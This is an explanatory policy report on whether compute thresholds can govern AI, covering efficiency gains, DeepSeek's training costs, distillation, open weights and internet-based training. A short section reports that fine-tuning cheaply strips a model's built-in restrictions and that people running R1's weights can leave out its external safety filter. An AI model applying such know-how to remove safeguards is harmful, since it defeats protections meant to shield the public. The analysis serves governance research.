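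The contest began in May 2024 with Karpathy's llm.c program, which took 45 minutes on this hardware. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record fell to three minutes by January 2025 and stayed near there until July, when it began falling again. A group of Yale students reached 81.2 seconds in May 2026, about 33 times faster than llm.c (*modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026).

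By March 2026, contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time 31-fold, to 1.43 minutes. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified these records by the source of their techniques. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques by 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by 1.6. One contributor made training about 30% faster mainly by switching to a newly released software library. The inventions included Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights, which Chinese developers later used in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

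The starting program followed GPT-2's 2019 design, and the first 20 records mostly added techniques that leading developers already used. Gundlach therefore uses the 31-fold gain as a proxy for progress since 2019, which gives about 1.6 times a year. The rate would be more than six times a year if the whole gain had come from discoveries made during those 22 months. He also finds that nearly all of the gain came from doing fewer operations, and only a factor of about 1.1 from using the chips better. Adding improvements in data would raise his yearly rate to about 2.2, though he considers that figure hard to interpret. METR notes that another researcher, Parker Whitfill, reached a similar yearly rate for operations.

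The price of a record run doesn't include the cost of finding the improvement. METR (2026) later estimated that the human labour behind each further 1% gain cost very roughly $2,500. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had AI agents work on a version of the contest that counts training steps. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 hours on H200s, a newer version of the H100. At $3 an hour, this would cost $42,000, almost exactly what GPT-2 cost. But only the first person to find an improvement has to pay for the search, because contributors publish their code and anyone with a suitable server can use the result for free.

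### Estimates for language models in general

GPT-2 is one small model. Ho and colleagues (2024) looked at more than 200 test results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, using two standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the passage of time, to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, an almost threefold reduction each year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time was about 2 to 22 months, which means a yearly reduction of between 1.5 and 64 times. The researchers acknowledge in an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that their approach does not measure progress on practical tasks such as coding and mathematics.

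Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in December 2025 that the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of about six each year. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated that the compute later developers need to match an ability someone has already shown falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, cites the whole range from 3 to 60. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI, and a high estimate supports its case for acting soon, but that does not make the estimate wrong.

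The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues mostly measured how well models predict text. An estimate of catching up also includes anything that helps a model match a rival on the tests people care about. One such shortcut is distillation from a stronger model, which can make the compute saving look very large because the total leaves out the stronger model's compute. A regulator should probably care about catching up, since a person with two servers can use these shortcuts too. But the high estimate depends on stronger models already existing, so it is not the rate at which someone working alone could improve their methods.

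*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay whose author disclaims expertise, disputes even the lower figures. It counts one big advance, the Transformer (the attention-based design behind most current language models), and perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018. The essay also points out that engineers have to work hard just to keep faster chips busy. A company that uses the same share of its chips' top speed as last year would appear to have made no progress in efficiency, even if its engineers had solved difficult problems.

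### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) challenge these yearly rates most directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, but at small scale they could account for less than a hundredfold.

The researchers began with a small modern Transformer and replaced one feature at a time with its older equivalent, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern features each saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold one.

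They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The benefit of a second change also grew with compute. Developers had followed advice from 2020 to spend most of their extra compute on bigger models, until researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that they should increase model size and training data at the same rate.

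Extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023, the moves from LSTMs to Transformers and to a better balance of data gave factors of 352 and 3.7. The total improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct was 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, they compare them on a logarithmic scale:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 88%

They conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. This makes a yearly rate of efficiency improvement hard to interpret. If a method's advantage grows with compute and companies use more compute every year, efficiency will seem to improve even if nobody invents a new method.

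No model in the experiments had more than 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. The total also leaves out gains from better data, because the researchers considered existing estimates too uncertain. In a later essay, Gundlach himself found a faster rate than the paper would predict. For 2019 to 2023, the paper implies that efficiency at GPT-2's scale improved 2.85-fold, while the speed-run implies 6.77-fold. He suspects that some speed-run tricks work only in the contest, but also that the paper missed some real innovations.

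This finding protects thresholds less than it may seem to. The "small" runs use around 10^18 FLOP, which an H100 can perform in under an hour. Sixteen H100s (two servers) running for a year can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, close to what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 (175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, or about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP). Someone with that much compute already gets much of the benefit of the Transformer and of balancing data against model size. They would benefit less from future methods that work best at 10^26 FLOP. If such a method reduced the compute needed by 90% at that scale but by only two thirds at 10^23, the largest developers could do ten times as much with their compute, while the owner of two servers could do three times as much.

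### How long a threshold might hold

Suppose a developer reaches a dangerous ability for the first time with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. For sixteen H100s to match it in a year, the compute required has to fall by a factor of 500. For one RTX 5090, which supplies about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP a year, it has to fall by about 38,000. If the requirement shrinks by the same factor every year, then:

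years = log(total reduction) / log(yearly reduction)

| Yearly reduction in compute | Until sixteen H100s can do it in a year | Until one RTX 5090 can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (speed-run) | 13.2 years | 22.5 years |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 5.7 years | 9.6 years |
| 6 times (Epoch AI) | 3.5 years | 5.9 years |
| 16 times (Scher, low) | 2.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 60 times (Scher, high) | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |

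*Own arithmetic. The times are until the run could start, so the model would be finished up to a year later.*

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the estimates describe past progress on particular tests, and nobody has measured how fast the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls. An ability such as planning a cyberattack might depend on a model's size, or on how much compute it uses when it runs, in ways that tests of text prediction don't measure. The gaming card may also have too little memory for the model, however efficient the training becomes.

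Scale-dependent gains would lengthen the times in the table, but other developments could shorten them. The table assumes that hardware never improves, but computing power became about 1.4 times cheaper each year between 2019 and 2024. If that continued, someone with the same budget would wait about 4.3 years at the threefold rate instead of 5.7. AI systems might also speed up the search for better methods. Four of the 77 speed-run records that METR studied credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of their ideas as deep, but one agent found a bug that human contributors had missed for months.

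Despite this uncertainty, the table helps in judging how often a government would have to revise its threshold. Heim and Koessler expect the link between a given threshold and the level of risk to weaken gradually, which would leave time to adjust it. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold each year, one that needed 10^26 FLOP would need 10^25 after about two years, and a legislature might keep up. If it falls 60-fold each year, the same drop would take less than seven months, which is too fast for most legislatures.

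Barnett argues that lowering the threshold would eventually stop working. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible. Barnett also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can take back a published method. The proposal Barnett builds on would therefore restrict some AI research as well as hardware.

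### Who reaches new abilities first

Pilz, Heim and Brown give a more hopeful reply in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They point out that greater efficiency lets more people afford to train a model of a given ability, but also lets everyone who already trains models get a better one for the same money. This includes the largest developers, so they tend to reach new abilities first. Governments can therefore use a threshold that covers only those developers to learn about an ability before it spreads, even if the threshold cannot stop the spread.

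Gundlach and colleagues' results support this argument, since the largest developers seem to gain the most from better methods. Their compute budgets are growing too. If training compute kept doubling every six months, the largest runs would use 128 times as much compute after the 3.5 years that sixteen H100s would need to catch up at Epoch's rate. By the time the owner of the two servers had matched an old model, the leaders would be much further ahead.

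The old model may still be dangerous, but the delay gives governments time to prepare. If officials learn that a large model can help design a pathogen, they could tighten the screening of DNA orders before smaller developers catch up. If the model can find flaws in widely used software, companies could fix them. By the table's figures, governments and companies would have between 1.5 and 13 years before sixteen chips could do the same training run, and less if someone published the weights or smaller developers could train on the model's outputs.

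The warning depends on a large developer looking for the ability, recognising it and reporting it, and the developer might not look for something outside its own field. The argument is weakest for specialised models. Evo, the DNA model trained with about as much compute as one H100 supplies in a year, has already helped researchers design working viruses. Its developers did not have to wait for a much larger general-purpose model to do this first, and a threshold of 10^26 would have given no warning.

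## DeepSeek and models built from other models

A model's training compute is a poor guide to its ability when part of that ability came from another model. The Chinese company DeepSeek provides two examples. It trained a large model with unusually little compute for its quality. In January 2025, it used a successor of that model to train much smaller ones, some of which can run on a gaming graphics card.

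### What DeepSeek-V3 and R1 took to train

DeepSeek released V3, a language model with open weights, in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the short formula gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The chip-hours are consistent with this. The main stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, which puts utilisation at 35%.

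Training V3 took a third of the compute that triggers the European Union's stricter duties and a thirtieth of the threshold in the American state laws. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models of 2024.

DeepSeek trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s for nearly two months, which is well beyond ordinary hardware. Sixteen of the same chips would have needed about twenty years. The company put the cost at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure excludes salaries, earlier research and trial runs. It is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the run with the method already worked out, but the method cost more to develop.

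A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it made by giving V3's base model further training in reasoning. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure. The model writes 16 answers to a question in mathematics or programming, and a program checks which are correct. Each answer then gets a score relative to the others:

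score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 point and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Correct answers then score about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6, and the training adjusts the weights accordingly. In a first version, R1-Zero, this training raised accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1 reached 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

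Training R1 and R1-Zero took a total of 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent of $2 an hour. This excludes V3's base model, which cost more than $5 million, and preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Even if every chip had run at full 16-bit speed, the reasoning stage would have added only about 5 × 10^23 operations, leaving R1 well below the EU threshold.

The base model mattered a great deal. DeepSeek had first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but their answers became repetitive as they grew longer, and their scores hardly improved. It saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

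### How distillation works

DeepSeek then used R1 to improve models that other companies had published. It collected questions, mostly in mathematics and programming, and had an intermediate version of R1 write several answers to each, including the reasoning. It discarded answers that were incorrect, hard to read or in mixed languages, which left about 600,000 examples. It added 200,000 more on subjects such as writing and translation, then trained six models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families to predict these examples token by token.

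The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, and the smaller models went through them two or three times. For a model with 32 billion parameters and three passes, the compute is:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4.3 × 10^9) × 3 ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Sixteen H100s could do this in under five days, for about $3,500 in rent. Creating the examples took another 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000.

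DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn as much without training on a larger model's outputs. It gave the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with 512 attempts in each step. After about five million attempts, that model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version.

Within weeks, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported an even smaller experiment in *s1*. They collected 59,029 difficult questions and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They discarded badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already answer. From the remaining 24,496 they chose 1,000, spread over 50 subjects and weighted towards long reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

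| Model | What it learned from | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Starting point for s1 | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 examples from Gemini | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | About 5 million attempts of its own | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 examples made with R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning and selected examples | 79.8% | 71.5% |

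*Scores as reported by DeepSeek and by Muennighoff and colleagues. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions.*

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so s1's gain over its starting model was nine more correct answers. The choice of training examples mattered more than their number. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave a score of 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% and took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. Only about 54% of the examples chosen for s1 had the right answer, so the model seems to have learned a way of working rather than a set of solutions.

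Distillation passes on some abilities better than others. The smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, three times GPT-4o's score. On the science questions, which require more factual knowledge, it scored 33.8% against GPT-4o's 49.9%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

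A better teacher model also improves the results. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on reasoning generated by R1 instead of Gemini, they obtained a better model, s1.1. Someone repeating the experiment in 2026 could choose a stronger teacher and base model without using more compute.

### Why "trained for $50" misleads

Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* made s1 widely known. The price is accurate for the last step of training, which took seven H100-hours. These cost $14 at $2 an hour and supply about 10^19 operations at 40% utilisation. The comparison with OpenAI is only partly right, since s1 beat an early version of o1 at mathematics but scored 59.6% on the science questions, where the early o1 scored 73.3%.

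The larger omission from s1's price is the model it started from, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens of training data. If the 32-billion-parameter version read all of them, its training took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's. Renting the chips for that would cost around $4.9 million, and s1's own training added about one part in 350,000. The price also leaves out the trial runs, the 59,029 answers that Gemini wrote, and what Google paid to develop Gemini.

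Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model already had the ability to reason and that their examples merely activated it. DeepSeek's failures with smaller models fit this explanation. If it is correct, s1 is poor evidence that someone can create a strong model for $50. Gizmodo itself noted that advancing the state of the art probably remains expensive. But a person with sixteen chips does not need to create a strong model, because Alibaba had already spent the $4.9 million and published the Qwen weights.

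Threshold rules are lenient about this kind of borrowing. The EU doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher in distillation, and a person who modifies an open model normally becomes responsible for it only after using a third of the original compute. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company could exploit the exclusion of teacher compute by training a teacher above 10^25 operations, never offering it in the EU, and selling a nearly equal student trained with less. Harned adds that this might fail, because officials could still designate the student based on its measured abilities.

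### The complaints about large-scale distillation

Even when a company keeps its model's weights secret, competitors can copy some of the model's abilities by training their own models on the answers it sells, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, and it attributed over 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. Anthropic based the attribution on internet addresses, data about the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a US House committee the same month.

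Anthropic did not publish the account records, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its competitors depend on its work. Still, the numbers are plausible. Sixteen million exchanges is about twenty times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its own distilled models.

DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained the base model of its earlier V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately include answers from OpenAI's models in the final phase. But it had noticed that some of the pages contained a significant number of such answers, and V3 may have learned from them indirectly. A developer can therefore benefit from a competitor's model without opening an account to use it, and a count of V3's training compute would not include that benefit.

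AI companies can watch for large distillation campaigns because thousands of accounts sending similar questions form a pattern. A repeat of the s1 experiment would be much harder to notice, since it needs at most 59,000 answers, which one account could collect slowly. If the teacher is an open model such as R1, the student's developer can produce the examples on private hardware, and no company has a record of the requests.

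### Fine-tuning and the loss of safeguards

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's restrictions, and the $200 experiment on Llama 2 Chat showed how little compute this takes. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek acknowledged that further training could compromise a public model's built-in protections. It also warned that better reasoning makes any dangerous plans a model produces more practical.

Part of R1's protection is a filtering system that DeepSeek runs on its own service, separate from the model's weights. A program compares each user's message with a list of risky terms and sends suspicious conversations to V3, which checks whether the answer should be withdrawn. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate without this system and superior with it. It recommended that others running the model set up something similar, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. Doing so requires no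 fine-tuning, and a compute threshold would not detect it.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways of governing models while they are in use. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them, and companies that run models for customers could apply many of these. Ansari finds that they work against a cooperative company and users of low or medium skill, but that none is adequate against a capable state running its own models. Fine-tuning removes the controls built into a model, though a platform's external controls can survive it. The ratings cover large commercial providers but not people running open models on their own machines, which Ansari treats as a gap. The ratings are also partly a matter of judgement, and a second person checked only seven of the twenty, disagreeing slightly on two.

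### More compute at the time of use

A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it use more computation on each question, which is known as inference scaling. One method is to make the model reason for longer, which Muennighoff and colleagues did crudely with s1. Whenever s1 was about to stop reasoning, their program removed the stop signal and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. Its AIME score rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, meaning it solved two more problems. The gain levelled off after about six repetitions, and the model sometimes got stuck in loops.

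Another method is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. With 64 attempts per problem, R1-Zero's score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason at length, rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Harned describes a third method, in which researchers combined six open models so that each could use the others' answers. The combination beat GPT-4o on a test of general helpfulness, without anyone training a new model.

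None of this adds to training compute. Ansari points out that the EU, the 2023 American order and the British code of practice all base their thresholds on training compute and do not cover inference. In a hypothetical case, a system that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might reach the same ability with 10^24 if it did enough extra computation on each answer. However, the results for GPT-4o suggest that extra inference cannot replace the right kind of training, and nobody has shown that it can make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute across abilities in general.

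The benefit of longer thinking also depends on the subject. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models with different amounts of thinking and found that more thinking was not yet effective for tasks that rely heavily on factual knowledge. This is some reassurance about dangers that depend on obscure facts, which a model cannot work out by thinking longer, but less about finding flaws in software, where a program can check each attempt, as in R1's training.

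Inference on a small scale takes little compute. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem. At two operations per active parameter per token, that is about 6.5 × 10^14 operations. Chips generate text much less efficiently than they train models, but sixteen H100s running at only 5% of their top speed could still work through about 100,000 such problems a day.

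Ansari notes that cloud companies could in principle check the identity of inference customers as well as training customers. This would be harder because inference arrives as many small requests, often from other programs, and examining them intrudes more on users' privacy than recording one large training run. These checks would also miss anyone who uses their own chips.

### What the best open models need

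Memory is the main limit on running a large open model privately. R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100s. Two servers can hold it, and renting them costs about $770 a day. At 4 bits per parameter, with some loss of quality, the weights take up about 336 gigabytes and would fit on one server, or just barely on eleven RTX 5090s. Other leading open models have been larger. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters and needs roughly 500 gigabytes at 4 bits.

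A single gaming card can run a distilled model. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 takes up about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, half the memory of an RTX 5090. It is somewhat less capable than R1, as the table of scores shows, but running it requires neither a data centre nor a cloud account.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Even at the fastest rate of progress in the previous section, the owner of sixteen H100s would have to wait a year and a half for training methods to improve enough to retrain a model that had taken 10^26 operations. If someone publishes a comparable model after four months, the owner can download it that day.

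Epoch's figure describes general ability, so an open model may lag by more or less in any particular field. It also depends on companies continuing to publish their best weights. But if the figure is roughly right for a dangerous ability, governments have only months between the first sign of that ability in a closed model and its spread to private hardware. Screening DNA orders more strictly or repairing widely used software could easily take longer.

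### Regulating releases instead of small training runs

For general-purpose models, released weights therefore matter more to owners of ordinary hardware than what they can train themselves. Someone with sixteen H100s can download the weights of V3 or Qwen2.5 for free, and training either model took more than fifteen times the compute those chips supply in a year.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that only a developer with millions of dollars and a large cluster could have trained these models, and that such developers are few and easy to identify. DeepSeek's paper on R1 lists its contributors by name. A government could require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, including how it behaves after being fine-tuned to remove its restrictions. The rule would apply to a few dozen companies and laboratories instead of millions of owners of gaming cards.

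This is a good argument for regulating releases, but it does not support the current thresholds. V3 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 both fall below 10^25 operations. So does the largest open Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, at about 7.8 × 10^24 if it was trained on the full dataset. A threshold of 10^24 would cover all three, but it would also cover Olmo 3, which a non-profit institute trained and published with its data so that others could study it. Testing before release would cost such an institute a larger share of its budget than it would cost Alibaba.

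Jurisdiction is a harder problem. American state laws have little power over a Chinese developer that publishes its weights on the internet, and restricting a model's sale in the EU doesn't remove the copies people already have. Most rules can tolerate an occasional violation, but a rule on releases has to stop every dangerous model before publication, in every country able to train one, because a single release makes the model available to everyone else. Ansari cites a related warning that restricting open weights without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

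The argument also applies less to specialised models. A small laboratory could train a DNA model like Evo without waiting for a large company to publish anything. Neither a rule on releases from large developers nor a threshold of 10^24 operations would cover that laboratory.

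## Training over the internet from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

The case for regulating releases assumes that training a strong general-purpose model takes a large cluster, and that officials can find the cluster's owner. Since 2024, several groups have trained language models on servers in different cities or countries, connected over the internet. The largest well-documented run, Covenant-72B, used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's main threshold. The model is far behind the leading ones, but the chips that trained it had no single owner.

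### Why chips normally share a building

Developers usually divide training by giving each group of chips a full copy of the model. Each group processes different text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then exchange and average these changes before starting the next batch of text, so that every copy stays identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips have to update each other several times a second.

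Inside a data centre, dedicated links carry hundreds of gigabits per second. A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what that would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. Sending and receiving one full set of changes, at 32 bits per parameter, would take:

2 × (6.71 × 10^11) × 32 / (6 × 10^7) ≈ 720,000 seconds, or about 8 days

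The run needed around 235,000 of these exchanges, so it would have lasted more than 5,000 years.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that makes the exchanges much rarer. Every site starts with the same weights and trains alone for many steps. It then works out how far its weights have moved and sends the difference to the others. The sites average the differences, update the shared model and start again. In its simplest form:

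new weights = old weights − α × average of (old weights − each site's weights)

The number α controls how far the shared model moves. If α is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models.

In the DiLoCo experiments, sites trained alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cut the data they sent 500-fold. But each site's copy of the model drifts from the others while it trains alone, and the loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting training compute by a third, according to Epoch AI. If that trend continues, 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model.

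Sites can also compress what they send. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position:

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times less data

Participants recorded what they left out of each update and added it to later ones, so small changes were not lost. They exchanged updates once every 30 steps, which brings the total reduction in communication to about 4,400-fold.

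### The public runs

Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, the first training run over the internet with 10 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes up to 14 servers working at once on three continents, using hardware supplied by 30 organisations and individuals. Each server trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates with the others. Prime Intellect approved the participants in advance.

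Anyone could join the Covenant-72B training run. It launched on 12 September 2025, according to *Checkpoint One*, a post by Templar, the team behind the run, which reported the results the following March. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues count at least 70 participants over the run in *Covenant-72B* (2026), with an average of 17 contributing to each round. Because strangers could send useless or harmful updates, a program called Gauntlet tested samples of these updates to see whether they improved the model. Gauntlet also chose which updates to include. Participants earned cryptocurrency through a blockchain network called Bittensor.

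| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Hardware | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 servers, each with 8 H100s | 32.7% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved participants | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | 67.1% |
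| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | Meta's own data centres | 65.6% |

*Compute is own arithmetic from the short formula. The scores are from Lidin and colleagues. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.*

INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, from the company Nous Research, did little or no better than guessing on MMLU. Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 70B with just over half the compute, though it did worse on some other tests, such as choosing sensible endings for short passages. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data and training recipes. Covenant's developers also had newer datasets to work with, since Meta released Llama 2 in 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned in 2026.

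Both runs were small enough to do at a single site. Sixteen H100s could supply INTELLECT-1's compute in under four months and Covenant-72B's in about two and a half years. A company could rent enough H100s for the larger run for about $670,000. The runs matter as evidence that training over the internet works, and Covenant-72B's participants lost only about 5% of their time to exchanging updates.

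The connections were probably faster than "ordinary internet" suggests. Lidin and colleagues report a download limit of 500 megabits per second and an exchange time of 70 seconds. But with 20 participants, each had to download nearly 40 gigabytes per round, which would take about ten minutes at that speed. The limit may have applied to each chip instead of each server.

Some later projects have more parameters than Covenant-72B, but none has published evidence of a larger completed run. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 100-billion-parameter model that Macrocosmos trained on 48 A100s in five American data centres. The company stopped after two days to save money, having trained on only 1.1 billion tokens, which took about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP. One H100 could do that much computation in under three weeks. 0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July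 2025, and said in March 2026 that it had begun retraining it in public. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* reports that Covenant's successors on Bittensor announced a trillion-parameter run, but the model they have published, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, has 10 billion parameters.

Each Covenant participant had to hold a full copy of the model, which took a server that costs about $50 an hour to rent. Orion instead gave each machine a few of the model's layers, and the machines passed their intermediate results along the chain, so a participant needs only one chip. Orion trained at about 65% of the speed that Cruz expects from the same chips in one building. Macrocosmos has a commercial interest in the method, and two days of training are weak evidence of a finished model's quality.

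Dividing a model this way could allow training on gaming cards, which individually have too little memory for a large model. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by an advocate of the approach, reports that the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of chips of different types, including gaming cards.

Reinforcement learning works better over slow connections than initial training does, because much of the work is generating answers, which machines can do separately. Prime Intellect used it to train *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on an existing open model. Contributors' machines generated answers, other machines checked that nobody had tampered with them, and a smaller group of machines updated the weights. Later tests by other researchers suggested that INTELLECT-2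 performed worse than the model it was built on, possibly for reasons unrelated to the decentralised method. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised cluster.

### How far internet training could grow

Covenant-72B's training compute was about five times the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. It would have needed 21 times as much compute to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and 210 times as much to reach the threshold in the American state laws. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known in 2025, used around 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

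Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. But the early growth started from tiny experiments. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and its report came out 15 months later, which works out to about fivefold growth a year. At that rate the gap would not close, although two runs are weak evidence of a trend.

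Whether growth continues depends mainly on how many chips the organisers can attract. The batch sizes and timings for Covenant-72B imply that its network performed about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, equivalent to roughly 170 H100s at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI compares such networks with two much larger ones:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. In 100 days at that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold.
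- Bitcoin's miners own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, thirty times the American threshold.

Both comparisons are generous. Folding@home's volunteers used machines they already had, and simulating proteins is very different from training a model. Bitcoin pays its miners, as Covenant paid its participants, but the payment has to stay attractive. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), Bittensor's currency lost at least a fifth of its value within hours in April 2026, when the founder of Covenant AI, the company behind the run, quit the network.

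Epoch AI concludes that internet training could grow enormously but is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. It could still pass a fixed legal threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a MIRI study, estimates that unregistered hardware could pass 10^24 FLOP if it cost about $1.6 million, 10^25 FLOP at about $31 million, and 10^26 FLOP at about $3.8 billion. These estimates extrapolate far beyond any scale that developers have tested.

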